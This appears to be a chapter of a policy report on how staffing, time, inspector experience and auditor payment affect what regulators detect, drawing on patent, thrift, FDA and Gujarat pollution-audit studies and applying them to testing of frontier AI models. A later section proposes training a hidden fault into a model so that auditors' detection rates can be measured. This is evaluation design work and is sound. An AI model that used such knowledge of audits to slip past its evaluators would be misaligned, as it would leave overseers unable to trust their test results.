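Examining a patent application is quite like reviewing a safety file, although a bad patent doesn't injure anyone. In both, a reviewer reads a technical document, looks for reasons to refuse it and makes a decision. The important error in patent review is granting a patent on something already known or obvious. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied whether examiners make this error more often when they have less time.

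The patent office sets the hours for each application according to its technical field and the examiner's pay grade. In AI, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. The office has left most of these allowances almost unchanged since 1976. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a unit, so promoted examiners shouldn't get easier ones. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether applicants had already filed in Europe or Japan, which an examiner can't influence, and found no meaningful change after promotions.

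The study followed nearly 9,000 examiners through about 1.16 million applications that the US patent office decided up to 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. It also examined 172,103 of the resulting patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply broadly similar standards but spend more on each application, so their decisions provide a rough check on the American ones.

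| Examiner's grade | Hours per AI application | Hours per compound-tool application | Change in grant rate from GS-7 (percentage points) | Change in share of granted patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | −2.4 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | −5.6 |
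| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, with partial authority to sign decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | −7.0 |

At the top grade, an examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, an increase of nearly 28 percent. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted separately for years of service, the rise was 10.3 points, which is still large compared with the office's overall grant rate of 68 percent. The last column suggests that examiners were making mistakes, which a higher grant rate alone doesn't prove. As examiners granted more patents, the average patent did worse in Europe and Japan, so the additional patents must have been below average in quality.

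The time cuts affected the slowest work most. To reject an application as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, whereas a single document is enough to show that an invention isn't new. Obviousness rejections fell as a share of all rejections by about five percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections for lack of novelty levelled out but didn't fall. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted, which suggests they were searching less.

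Promotion changes other things besides hours. Reduced supervision could make examiners careless at the two highest steps, where they gain authority to sign off on their own decisions, but the grant rate also rose at lower grades, where formal supervision stayed the same. Higher pay is also an unlikely explanation, because grant rates don't jump when examiners get raises within a grade. Informal supervision may have loosened at every promotion, and Frakes and Wasserman can't rule that out. They consider it less plausible because there is no clear reason carelessness would affect obviousness rejections more than other rejections.

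The study also found that examiners who stay in one grade, where hours per application are fixed, eventually grant a smaller share of applications. From their ninth year at GS-14 onward, their grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners may be learning to write better rejections, but then lose the time they need to do so when they are promoted. For the lower grades, this evidence comes mainly from examiners who waited longest for promotion, so it may not apply to those promoted faster.

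Frakes and Wasserman also suggest that their findings challenge the common belief that retaining examiners is vital to patent quality. That conclusion depends heavily on how this office allots examiners' time. A veteran who leaves takes useful knowledge with them, but the newcomer who replaces them gets nearly twice as many hours per application. A regulator that gave both the same time would lose much more from turnover.

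Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or some 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year, if all examiners had as much time per application as those at grade GS-7. They later estimated that doubling every examiner's time would cut the rate by 19 points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Either change would require many more examiners or a longer queue.

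### Savings banks whose supervisors resigned

Patent examiners lose hours gradually, but savings and loan associations in five southern states lost their supervisors almost at once. These associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly for home mortgages. Until 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. That year its parent board in Washington ordered it to move to Dallas, and Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure the effect of supervision.

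Studies of supervision usually face two difficulties, which Manela (2018) described in discussion slides on *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. Supervisors may pay more attention to riskier banks, which can make supervision look harmful, and a bad economy can both increase risk and reduce supervision. Neither problem obviously applies to the move to Dallas. Texas politicians had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's representatives in Congress had blocked them until their influence waned. The official justification was better transport links.

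According to an earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, the bank's president had warned that supervisors would be hard to replace. But relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the other 11 were clerical staff or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors to watch almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

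The people who left were the supervisors, who used their judgement to assess the quality of loans and managers and could press a thrift's directors to fix problems. Most of the examiners stayed. They worked for the board in Washington and mainly checked the books for compliance with technical rules. Even so, the disruption reduced examinations per thrift by 28 percent, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day instead of several days. In 1984 the proportion of the district's examiners who were trainees was about twice the national figure.

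Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere. Both groups followed the same rules on capital and lending. Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier property investments, such as loans to developers. Before the move, these investments had been growing at similar rates in both groups. Afterwards, their share of assets rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported ratio of capital to assets rose slightly, but only because they used accounting devices more. Without those devices, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

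The region's oil economy is the most obvious alternative explanation. To test it, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states that depended little on oil, and still found more risk-taking in Arkansas. Texas thrifts, which had a reputation for reckless lending, behaved no differently from others in the district. Most convincingly, similar commercial banks in the same places, under a different supervisor, showed no comparable change.

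In early 1986 the other 11 districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year. Staff eventually sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The risky share of the district's assets stopped growing relative to other districts at about the time the outsiders arrived. The outsiders had no first-hand knowledge of the district's thrifts, but they knew how to supervise thrifts in general, so their success is weak evidence of what new recruits could have done.

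Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision led to about 24 additional failures, costing the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They inferred the number of failures by measuring how strongly risky loans and weak capital predicted failure in other districts and applying that relationship to the additional risk in this one. The evidence on late detection is more direct. A year before they failed, the district's failed thrifts were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have capital below the legal minimum. Failures there also cost about 30 percentage points more as a share of the thrift's assets, after adjusting for local conditions and the thrift's finances.

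This evidence comes from a single episode in one region, shortly after deregulation, and something else may have affected thrifts there but not commercial banks. The loss of staff was also so extreme that we may learn little from it about smaller cuts. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* offers evidence on smaller differences in supervision. Large US banks that rank among the biggest in their region get more supervisory attention than similar banks elsewhere that don't. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans and were less volatile, with no loss of growth or profitability. So extra attention seems to help even when a bank already has a basic level of supervision. The evidence on headcount alone is less consistent. Kandrac and Schlusche cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found no relationship between the number of bank examiners and how lenient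 regulators were.

### How far the results apply to AI

Of these findings, the one on patents probably applies best to the testing of frontier models in the United States and Britain, because running out of time has a similar consequence for patent examiners and model testers. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't justify a refusal has to grant the patent. A testing centre that hasn't finished its work likewise can't stop a release. FDA reviewers of drugs and medical devices, which have similar systems of fees and deadlines, are in a stronger position because the company has to make the case for approval. They can let a deadline pass if they have doubts, though the agency faces consequences if this happens often.

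The patent study also suggests which checks a hurried team will drop. Examiners kept making the quick rejections but made fewer of the slow ones. With an AI model, the slow work might be watching it work on a task for several days, or trying hundreds of ways around a safeguard. A standard set of questions takes far less time, so a team with only a week could run it in full and produce a report that looks complete. This is an analogy, not a finding about AI evaluators, but it is a reason to ask what a test covered as well as how long it lasted.

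The size of the effects is much harder to carry over to AI. Patent examiners work from documents, and an extra ten hours lets them do more of much the same searching. Someone testing a frontier model has to design experiments, and may need computing time or access to internal versions that the developer controls. If one of those is missing, more hours won't help much, just as extra time has no effect in the detection formula when nobody knows how to find the defect.

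AI defects may also be harder to count afterwards. Thrifts had to keep filing financial reports after their supervisors had gone, and foreign patent offices examined many of the same inventions. An AI model's dangerous capability can stay hidden until someone uses it, so a count of known failures would be a poor measure of what understaffed evaluators missed. The approach that worked for patents would be more informative. A second team with more time could test the same models and record what the first team missed. Both teams would have to test the same version with the same safeguard settings for the results to be comparable.

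That is difficult because AI products change. A drug's chemical structure stays the same after approval, so reviewers could in principle have foreseen at least some of the later problems. An AI developer, however, can retrain a model or connect it to new tools a month after the tests. The thrift study is more relevant because supervisors were watching businesses that kept changing, and the damage came from loans that thrifts made after the supervisors left. A regulator that put all its technical staff into premarket review would face the same problem with AI, even if its reviewers never missed anything.

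AI developers may not react as the thrifts did. Thrift supervisors could press for corrections, and an insurance fund covered much of the loss when a thrift failed. The US and British testing bodies can't order fixes, so developers may have less reason to change their behaviour when those bodies lose staff. The EU's AI Office does have that power, so losing its evaluators would be closer to what happened in Little Rock.

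Replacing the staff would also be harder. In 1986 the Dallas office could borrow 250 people who already did the same job under the same national rules. Only a handful of government bodies test frontier models, so one that lost its evaluators would have few places to borrow replacements from.

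## Inspection records and field trials: experience, repeat visits and who pays the auditor

The savings-bank study followed an office that lost nearly all its supervisors at once, but most regulators lose inspectors a few at a time. Researchers can compare what different inspectors find in similar places, or what one inspector finds on first and later visits to the same place. Four studies of this kind cover drug factories, medical-device plants, food businesses and suppliers to international brands. Most suggest that practice helps inspectors find violations, while familiarity with a firm makes them find fewer. But when two inspectors would have disagreed, inspection records rarely show who was right. In two randomised trials in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers could check results against independent measurements. They also tested changes that regulators seldom try, such as taking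 the choice of auditor away from the firm.

### Which inspector arrives, and at what time of day

FDA investigators have wide latitude in how they inspect drug factories. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, found that inspection results varied considerably between investigators. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, gives detailed figures for 14,162 inspections by 783 investigators at 3,753 factories between 1990 and 2003. The measure is whether an inspection ended in "official action indicated", the most serious of three outcomes, which can lead to a recall or a warning letter.

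In their draft, Macher and colleagues adjust for the factory's products, its previous result and the reason for the visit. Of the investigators they could assess individually, 18 percent still differed significantly from the average investigator. Inspections by this group were on average 17 percentage points more likely to end in official action. The difference was 44 points for the strictest investigator.

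Recent practice explained some of this variation. An investigator with ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 points more likely to call for official action than one with five. For an investigator with 15, the difference was only slightly larger, at 24 points. Inspections done 12 to 24 months earlier generally made no significant difference, perhaps because investigators forget. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were 26 points more likely to call for official action, but those who had taken one on active ingredients were 33 points less likely.

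The mixed results for training point to a weakness in the measure. The course on active ingredients may have taught investigators to recognise harmless irregularities, or it may have made them too lenient, and nobody re-inspected the factories to find out which. Macher and colleagues doubt that investigators were lenient because they hoped firms would hire them, since training and practice would then have mattered less than they did. This is a reasonable argument that favouritism doesn't explain all of the results, but some investigators could still have favoured firms for that reason. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size, which may differ in the published version.

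If these differences reflect skill, they raise the number of missed failures even when average skill stays the same. Under the detection formula, a reviewer with a λ of 0.01 and 150 hours misses 22 percent of defects. If half of an office's reviewers have a λ of 0.015 and the other half 0.005, the average is still 0.01, but the office misses 29 percent because the weaker half's extra misses outnumber the stronger half's extra catches.

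The number of violations an inspector cites can also vary over a single day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses, in which inspectors cited an average of 2.4 violations. According to the study's supplement, each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced the number of citations per inspection by 3.7 percent. Inspectors also cited 5 percent fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past the end of their usual working day, mainly because they finished sooner. Fatigue from earlier inspections reduced both minor and critical citations, while these late visits produced fewer minor citations but no clear drop in the critical ones, which relate more directly to food poisoning.

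Each violation an inspector found at one business also raised the count at the next by 1.7 percent. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if this effect doubled and the effects of fatigue and late visits disappeared. They treat the additional citations as real violations that inspectors currently miss. That is plausible for violations missed because of fatigue, but an inspector who has just seen many violations might also judge the next business too harshly.

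A regulator that copes with vacancies by giving each remaining inspector more visits a day may therefore miss more problems than it would expect from its hours per inspection, because an inspector can find less on the fifth visit of the day than on the first, even when both take the same time.

### When the same inspector comes back

If an inspector finds fewer violations on a repeat visit, the firm may have fixed its problems or the inspector may have missed more. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided this ambiguity by looking at what happened after the inspection. It followed US medical-device plants for seven years and measured the hazard of a recall, which is the rate at which recalls occurred at a given time. Ball argued that recalls were a more objective measure because they are "hard to manipulate", as quoted in Cutting Tool Engineering's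 *UI study*. Recalls also depend on surveillance, but all these plants were under the same national system.

The sample contained 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to DOTmed's *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA* (2017). Inspection results predicted recalls. In one of the models in the study's appendix, plants that needed no action after an inspection had a recall hazard about a third lower than plants that faced official action. But the results became less informative as an investigator returned to the same plant. The recall hazard also rose. Compared with the hazard after an investigator's first visit, it was 21 percent higher after the second and 57 percent higher after the third.

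Ball and colleagues tested whether the FDA was sending the same investigators back to its most troublesome plants, and found that neither recent recalls nor the previous inspection result predicted how often an investigator had been to a plant. Plants making the highest-risk devices did get more repeat visits from the same investigators, but the analysis adjusts for device type. The pattern also held when they compared each investigator's inspections only with that investigator's other inspections. On repeat visits, investigators called for official action about as often as before, although the plants went on to have more recalls. This is consistent with familiar investigators overlooking a decline, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish it.

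The 57 percent figure depends on a small part of the data, because only 285 of the inspections were third or later visits. Only 80 of the recalls were Class I, which the FDA reserves for defects that could kill or seriously injure someone. The finding is therefore mainly about Class II, the large middle category, and may or may not hold for the worst failures.

Ibanez and Toffel found that food inspectors who returned to a business cited 11 percent fewer violations than on their first visit, even though they stayed about 8 percent longer. The drop is about as large as the effect of three hours' fatigue. The inspectors may have been talking to the manager or explaining rules instead of looking for breaches, and the businesses may also have improved. Since the inspectors stayed longer, they probably didn't assume all was well and rush.

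The private auditors who check working conditions for international brands show the same pattern. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries by one large auditing company. They counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and compared different audits of the same factory. Teams reported fewer violations if they included someone who had audited the factory before. Missed violations can be deadly. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that passed an audit in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

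Familiarity could lead to missed failures in at least two ways. First, the inspector may stop checking parts of the plant that were fine last time, or may give friendly managers the benefit of the doubt. Second, the firm may learn what this inspector looks for and attend to that at the expense of everything else. Reminding inspectors to stay vigilant would help only with the first problem, because in the second even an alert inspector can report a well-run plant.

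### Rotation within an experienced staff

High turnover guarantees auditors who are new to a factory, and such auditors found more violations. But it also leaves teams with less auditing experience, which was linked to finding fewer. Short and colleagues measured experience by the longest time any team member had worked for the auditing company. Among teams with no one over about 30, those with five years' experience reported roughly a quarter more violations than those with none, after adjustment for age. Each additional year added less. Teams with more in-house training in auditing skills also reported more violations.

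The four studies differ more on general experience than on repeat visits:

| Study | Measure | More experience or recent practice | Same inspector returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macher and colleagues | Official action after drug-factory inspections | 20 points more likely with ten inspections in the past year than with five | Not measured |
| Ball and colleagues | Recalls after device-plant inspections | Almost no relationship with inspections elsewhere | Hazard 21% higher on the second visit, 57% on the third |
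| Ibanez and Toffel | Violations in food inspections | Slightly more violations | 11% fewer violations |
| Short and colleagues | Violations in supplier audits | About a quarter more with five years' service than with none (younger teams) | Fewer violations |

The result for device plants is the strongest challenge to the view that experience helps, because it is the only one of the four to use later failures. Experienced investigators may write up more violations without preventing more recalls. Or most investigators in the sample may already have had enough experience, since they had done an average of about 23 inspections at other plants. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it provides little evidence about an office full of beginners.

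All-male teams also reported fewer violations than teams with women. Short and colleagues suggest that the factory workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to female auditors, and that men and women tend to notice different things.

Together these findings support rotating plants among experienced inspectors. Ball and colleagues estimated that never sending an FDA investigator to the same device plant twice would cut recalls by about 100 a year, or 20 percent, and add $800,000 in travel costs, according to DOTmed. That is about $8,000 per recall avoided. The estimate assumes that repeat visits cause the whole increase in recalls, and the FDA hasn't tested it.

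A complete ban on repeat visits may not be the best rule. In the appendix, each return visit straight after the investigator's own last inspection was linked to a recall hazard about 22 percent higher. A return visit after a colleague had inspected the plant in between was linked to a hazard about 40 percent lower. Only 423 inspections were of this second kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But it makes sense that investigators would do a good job when they know the plant and also know that a colleague has just inspected it and will inspect it again. Two specialists taking turns could keep their knowledge of a product and still check each other.

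This arrangement is vulnerable to turnover. If one of the two leaves, the other has to make every visit or hand some to a person who doesn't know the field. Losing one person can therefore leave a small office with both lost skill and excessive familiarity.

Rotation also has drawbacks that the food and device studies barely capture. The average food inspection lasted an hour, so a new inspector had little to learn about the premises. If a reviewer needs 50 hours to understand a complicated design, each rotation would require another 50. Macher and colleagues report that the FDA already tries to vary who visits each drug factory, and that both manufacturers and investigators said this discourages some firms from fixing inefficient processes. Investigators differ so much that a firm that changes its production process risks getting one who objects. Common training and written standards would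 reduce this problem, but they might also lead inspectors to miss the same things.

### Who pays the auditor

Rotating auditors can't do much if they have a financial reason not to report what they find. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did. In their data, brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews gave no sign that brands based this decision on a supplier's record. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because suppliers with fewer violations paid more often, but only an experiment could rule that out.

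Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a field experiment in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the experiment normally hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions.

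The rules included most of the safeguards a reformer might ask for. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported. The state's pollution regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review, which left auditors with even less reason to be accurate.

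The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
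- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of the other plants, where the auditors didn't expect checks. Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low reading. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80 percent.

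Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same season, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from the new system attracting more honest or more capable auditors. A regulator that hires skilled examiners may therefore still miss defects if those examiners have good reasons not to find them.

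About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. That is modest compared with the usual differences between plants, but the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it often imposed penalties when it had evidence.

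In the earlier delegation formula, re-examining a fifth of the delegates' work added little as long as their honesty stayed the same. The Gujarat trial suggests that a regulator should do it anyway, because checks can make delegates more honest. Back-checks there covered only a fifth of the readings, but they were part of a package that eliminated most false readings. They probably helped mainly because auditors reported more honestly when they knew that someone competent might recheck their work.

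The trial can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with back-checks. If auditors received higher fees without back-checks, they could keep the money and report what the plant wanted. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy in the second year brought a further improvement. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part, such as random assignment, should not expect the full effect.

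Two years is also a short time, and auditors and plants might eventually find ways around the new rules, for instance by bribing the back-checkers. The flat fee was nearly double the 24,000 rupees that plants in the old system reported paying on average, and the back-checks required additional technical staff.

### Why doubling the inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran in Gujarat at the same time, this one on the regulator's own inspectors. The regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen half of nearly a thousand plants, and the researchers measured pollution and compliance with the legal limits. The plants with more visits complied only slightly more often, though they should have become much cleaner if more inspectors meant fewer violations.

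The explanation lies mainly in which plants received the extra visits. The regulator's officials normally chose where to go and concentrated on the plants they suspected of being the worst. The researchers estimated that half the plants got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest-looking ones might get ten. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so most went to plants that weren't extreme polluters, and they found fewer of the worst violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. Since severe penalties were mostly for extreme violations, a plant slightly over the limit could receive another visit and still have little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

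The researchers fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to the experimental data to separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of which plants were visited. In the model, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Unlike the finding that extra visits had a weak effect, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. But it fits the common-sense expectation that local knowledge helps officials choose which plants to inspect.

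The result is evidence against relying on hiring alone. Inspectors who don't know where to look, or whose findings have no consequences, may add very little. Gujarat may still have had too few inspectors. An agency that hired more people and let its experienced officials direct them would probably do better than the trial did, though the added visits would still go to progressively less suspicious plants. The researchers also found that the officials had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring could have helped them choose plants more effectively.

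When an experienced official leaves, the regulator loses knowledge of which plants to suspect, and headcount figures don't record that loss. Rotation can have the same effect unless inspectors pass on what they have learned. A regulator could keep the benefits of both familiarity and rotation by having officials who know a firm help decide when it needs an inspection and sending someone else to carry it out.

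### Whether anyone could back-check an AI audit

In many outside checks on AI models, the developer selects the assessor, as in the financial arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Device makers likewise select and pay private reviewers under the FDA's third-party programme. This doesn't prove that AI assessors bias their reports, but qualifications, regular recertification and limits on repeat business are weak grounds for confidence, since Gujarat's rules required all of them.

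The Gujarat design could be tried on AI fairly directly. A government that licensed auditors of AI models could assign them to developers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. By a rough calculation, a simple trial would need about 40 audits under each system to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in false reports as large as Gujarat's. To detect an 11 percent drop in findings, like the one for returning food inspectors, it would need about 1,500 under each. The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. An experiment on who pays the auditor is therefore conceivable, but one on rotation would need too many audits unless it counted individual tests instead.

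Deciding what the right answer is poses a harder problem. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same outlet and with the same equipment. Emissions change from day to day, and the median back-check came ten days after the audit visit, but the differences average out over many readings. Some AI tests come close to this. Attack code written by a model either breaks into the target software or doesn't, and a second team can rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of the model. The model's answers may vary between runs, but this variation is manageable, like the daily changes in emissions.

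In other evaluations, a second team can show that the first missed something by getting a model to give dangerous help that the first team could not obtain. If neither team succeeds, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be safe or both teams may have lacked the skill or time. Where the auditor has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, two competent people can disagree, and no measurement can settle the matter. Bonuses for agreeing with the back-check would then be harmful, because an auditor could earn them by guessing what the second team would probably conclude.

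Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Applied to AI, a testing body could train a hidden fault into a model and give it to auditors without telling them what it was. Because the testing body would know the right answer, which nobody does for real models, the share of auditors who found the fault would directly estimate the probability of detection. The estimate would hold for faults that somebody already knew how to create, and a frontier model's most dangerous failure may not be one of them.

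## FDA records: AI-enabled medical devices, recalls and staff losses

The FDA has reviewed medical devices that use AI since 1995, when it authorised two systems that screened for cervical cancer. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total at about 1,600 in September 2026. Programs that analyse medical images are the largest group. The agency publishes records of recalls and reported injuries, and it lost about a fifth of its workforce in 2025. These devices may therefore eventually be a good test of whether a regulator with fewer technical staff misses more AI failures, but the main recall studies so far use data from before the losses.

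### How a device reaches the market

Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its device has the same intended use as one already legally on sale, called the predicate, and is "substantially equivalent" to it. If the new device works differently, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions.

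A 510(k) doesn't usually require a clinical trial. For an AI program that reads scans, the evidence is often its performance on a stored set of past cases. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, pointed out in a Reuters investigation that the predicate may not use AI at all (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

There are two stricter routes. De Novo review is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The FDA judges such a device on its own merits, and later makers can then use it as a predicate. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

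Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for studies of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The search would have missed studies that companies neither registered nor published, but even if there were many, most devices would still lack such evidence.

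This limits what reviewers can find, no matter how many there are. Suppose a program misreads images from a type of scanner that the maker left out of its tests. A skilled reviewer may notice the omission and ask for more data, but the errors will not be in the file.

### Fees, deadlines and outside reviewers

Device makers help pay for reviews through user fees, under agreements that they and the FDA renegotiate every five years. In the current agreement, companies accepted higher fees in return for more than 500 new hires at the FDA's device centre, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The FDA also committed to a target of deciding 95 percent of 510(k)s within 90 "FDA days", which exclude time a file is on hold while the maker answers questions. For most premarket approvals, the target is 90 percent within 180 FDA days.

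The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 keeps similar timing targets but drops the specific hiring goals. Instead, the centre would report the number of employees in each office twice a year, according to MedTech Dive. Device makers had pushed for these figures to help ensure that promised hiring took place, according to FDA minutes of the negotiations.

For some low- and moderate-risk devices, the maker can instead pay an accredited private organisation to carry out the 510(k) review. The organisation sends its review and a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the final decision, normally within 30 days. This should free the agency's own reviewers for harder submissions, but the FDA often repeated the outside reviewers' work. In the fee agreement that took effect in 2017, it promised to strengthen the programme so that it could stop routinely repeating that work.

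The FDA's re-reviews suggest that it had doubts about quality, but they don't show how many dangerous defects the outside reviewers missed. Comparing recall rates wouldn't show that either, because the programme excludes many of the riskiest devices. The re-reviews could be more informative, and would work like the back-checks in Gujarat, if the FDA published how often it found a serious problem that the first reviewer had missed.

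### Who left the device centre

The FDA's device centre, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), had 2,260 employees in 2024. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired many FDA staff who were still on probation, most of whom had been there for less than two years. *Firing of FDA probationary staff creates widespread uncertainty* (2025), from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reported at least 17 dismissals in the office that reviews radiology devices and 17 in the office for technology innovation. It also quoted a lawyer's estimate that 200 device staff lost their jobs on the weekend of the firings. Pink Sheet's *Weekend US FDA Layoffs Cost Device Center Many AI And Digital Health* reported that scores of the agency's AI and digital-health staff were among those affected.

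The April round cut another 200 or so people from the centre, this time mainly administrative workers, according to Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers*. By then the FDA had called back many of the people it fired in February, but longtime employees were retiring early or taking other jobs.

ProPublica's *How Deeply Trump Has Cut Federal Health Agencies* used the health department's staff directory to estimate that the centre had lost 22 percent of its workforce by August 2025. That would be about 500 of the 2,260 employees, although the directory may count staff differently. The two rounds of cuts covered only about 400 people, some of whom came back, so voluntary departures probably account for much of the loss. These departures matter for detection because early retirees take far more experience with them than probationary employees do.

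The FDA lost a larger share of its AI specialists. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, and that about 15 then left or lost their jobs. The division's scientists had tried to "break" the AI models in devices by testing them in many clinical situations and checking whether performance got worse over time. They also explained the technology to senior regulators. A former employee said some of those regulators had "no idea" how it worked.

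| Group | Before the cuts | Reported loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA as a whole | About 21,000 | 21%, or more than 4,400 people, by January 2026 | Federal personnel data, in MedTech Dive |
| Device centre | 2,260 | 22% by August 2025 | ProPublica |
| Imaging, diagnostics and software division | About 40 | About 15 people | FDA insiders, in Reuters |
| Digital Health Center of Excellence (AI device policy) | About 30 | About a third | FDA insiders, in Reuters |

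Losing 15 of 40 specialists could do more harm than losing the same share of general reviewers. The remaining specialists may not have time to look at every file, and general reviewers may not recognise a flaw in how a developer trained or tested a model.

It is unclear how far the centre has recovered. Its 2025 annual report left out the staff total included in earlier reports, and neither a health department spokesperson contacted by MedTech Dive nor a later freedom-of-information request provided one. In August 2026 Mark Leahey, who heads a manufacturers' association, told a public meeting that net new hires in device review had fallen over the last few years, MedTech Dive reported.

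The FDA has done some rehiring. The health department said in early 2026 that the agency was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but the government's jobs site listed only 13 FDA openings on 25 March. In October, device officials said they were focused on restaffing, and RAPS's *Tarver* said the FDA's device centre was on a "recruiting tear". *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies across the agency in November.

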